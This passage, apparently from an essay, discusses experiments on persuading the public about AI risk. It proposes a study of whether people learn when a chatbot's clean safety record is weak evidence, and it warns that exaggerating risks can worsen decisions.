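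Adding counterarguments reversed the direction of the effect, according to a reader's comment on the AI Impacts blog. The reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply, but worried that this might reverse the direction again. If people's beliefs swing towards whichever side spoke last, they are not weighing the arguments, and a message that works well in a trial could lose its effect as soon as someone answers it, as someone does with most warnings about AI.

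### Testing a rebuttal of the inference

None of these experiments tested whether people reassured by AI's clean record reason better after hearing why it should reassure them less. The trials of growth estimates corrected people's reasoning about a virus, not about AI. The trials of messages about AI measured concern, preference or support for action, all of which a frightening message can raise without giving an argument.

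Researchers could run the missing test fairly easily. One group of participants would read a plain explanation of why a clean record is weak evidence about systems unlike those that produced it. The explanation could use Russell's chicken as an example, or a table showing how far four clean years should change a belief. A second group would read a frightening story, containing no argument, about an AI catastrophe, and a third would read about something unrelated.

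Everyone would then rate, out of 10, how reassuring they find two records. In the first, millions of people have safely used a chatbot for years to check their spelling, and will now use the same version for the same purpose. In the second, a company cites that chatbot's record as proof that a far more capable system will be safe with access to a laboratory. Suppose the third group gives both records a 7. If the explanation works, the first group might give the spelling record a 7 and the laboratory one a 3. People who are only alarmed might give both a 4.

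The difference between the two ratings would show whether people had learned when to trust a record. The researchers could add a sceptic's reply halfway through, to see whether it undoes the lesson, and ask everyone again after a few months. The delay matters because even the rise in insurance purchases after a real flood was temporary, and a three-minute article is unlikely to have a more lasting effect. A general lesson about evidence may last longer than fear, though, because people can practise it on other subjects.

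### When a correction goes too far

Persuading people that they have underestimated a risk can leave them worse off, even when they have underestimated it. Suppose a precaution reduces welfare by 5 units and would prevent a loss of 100, so it is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 5 per cent. The true chance is 2 per cent, but Daniel thinks it is 1 per cent and does nothing, which is still the right decision. A frightening article then convinces him that the chance is 10 per cent, so he takes a precaution that is not worth taking. If the true chance had been 8 per cent, the same article would have improved his decision.

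Nobody knows the true chance of an AI catastrophe, so nobody can say whether people overestimate or underestimate it. If they overestimate it, they may support rules that delay useful medicines or leave powerful AI in the hands of a few large companies. If they underestimate it, the loss could be far greater and permanent. That is a good reason to accept some precautions that may prove unnecessary, but it does not make every precaution worthwhile or justify telling people that a risk is higher than the evidence suggests.

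Corrections of growth estimates can overshoot too. Someone who learns that people underestimate exponential growth may raise all her forecasts, including those for things that grow steadily or are about to level off. The experiments on COVID-19 asked only about exponential growth, so a participant who had only learned to give bigger numbers would have looked like one who had learned to reason better. Future trials should include some quantities that grow by a constant amount and check that people's estimates of them stay the same.

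The wording of a warning after an accident carries a similar risk. People become more cautious when they think of a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, so campaigners may be tempted to describe every AI accident this way. If the accident could never have become a catastrophe, people who later learn this may trust the next warning less because of the false-alarm effect.

People who learn that a clean record can mislead might conclude that it never counts as evidence, and dismiss even a decade of safe use. The explanation should therefore include examples in which the record is good evidence, such as the airliner's, and say which results should reassure people about AI.
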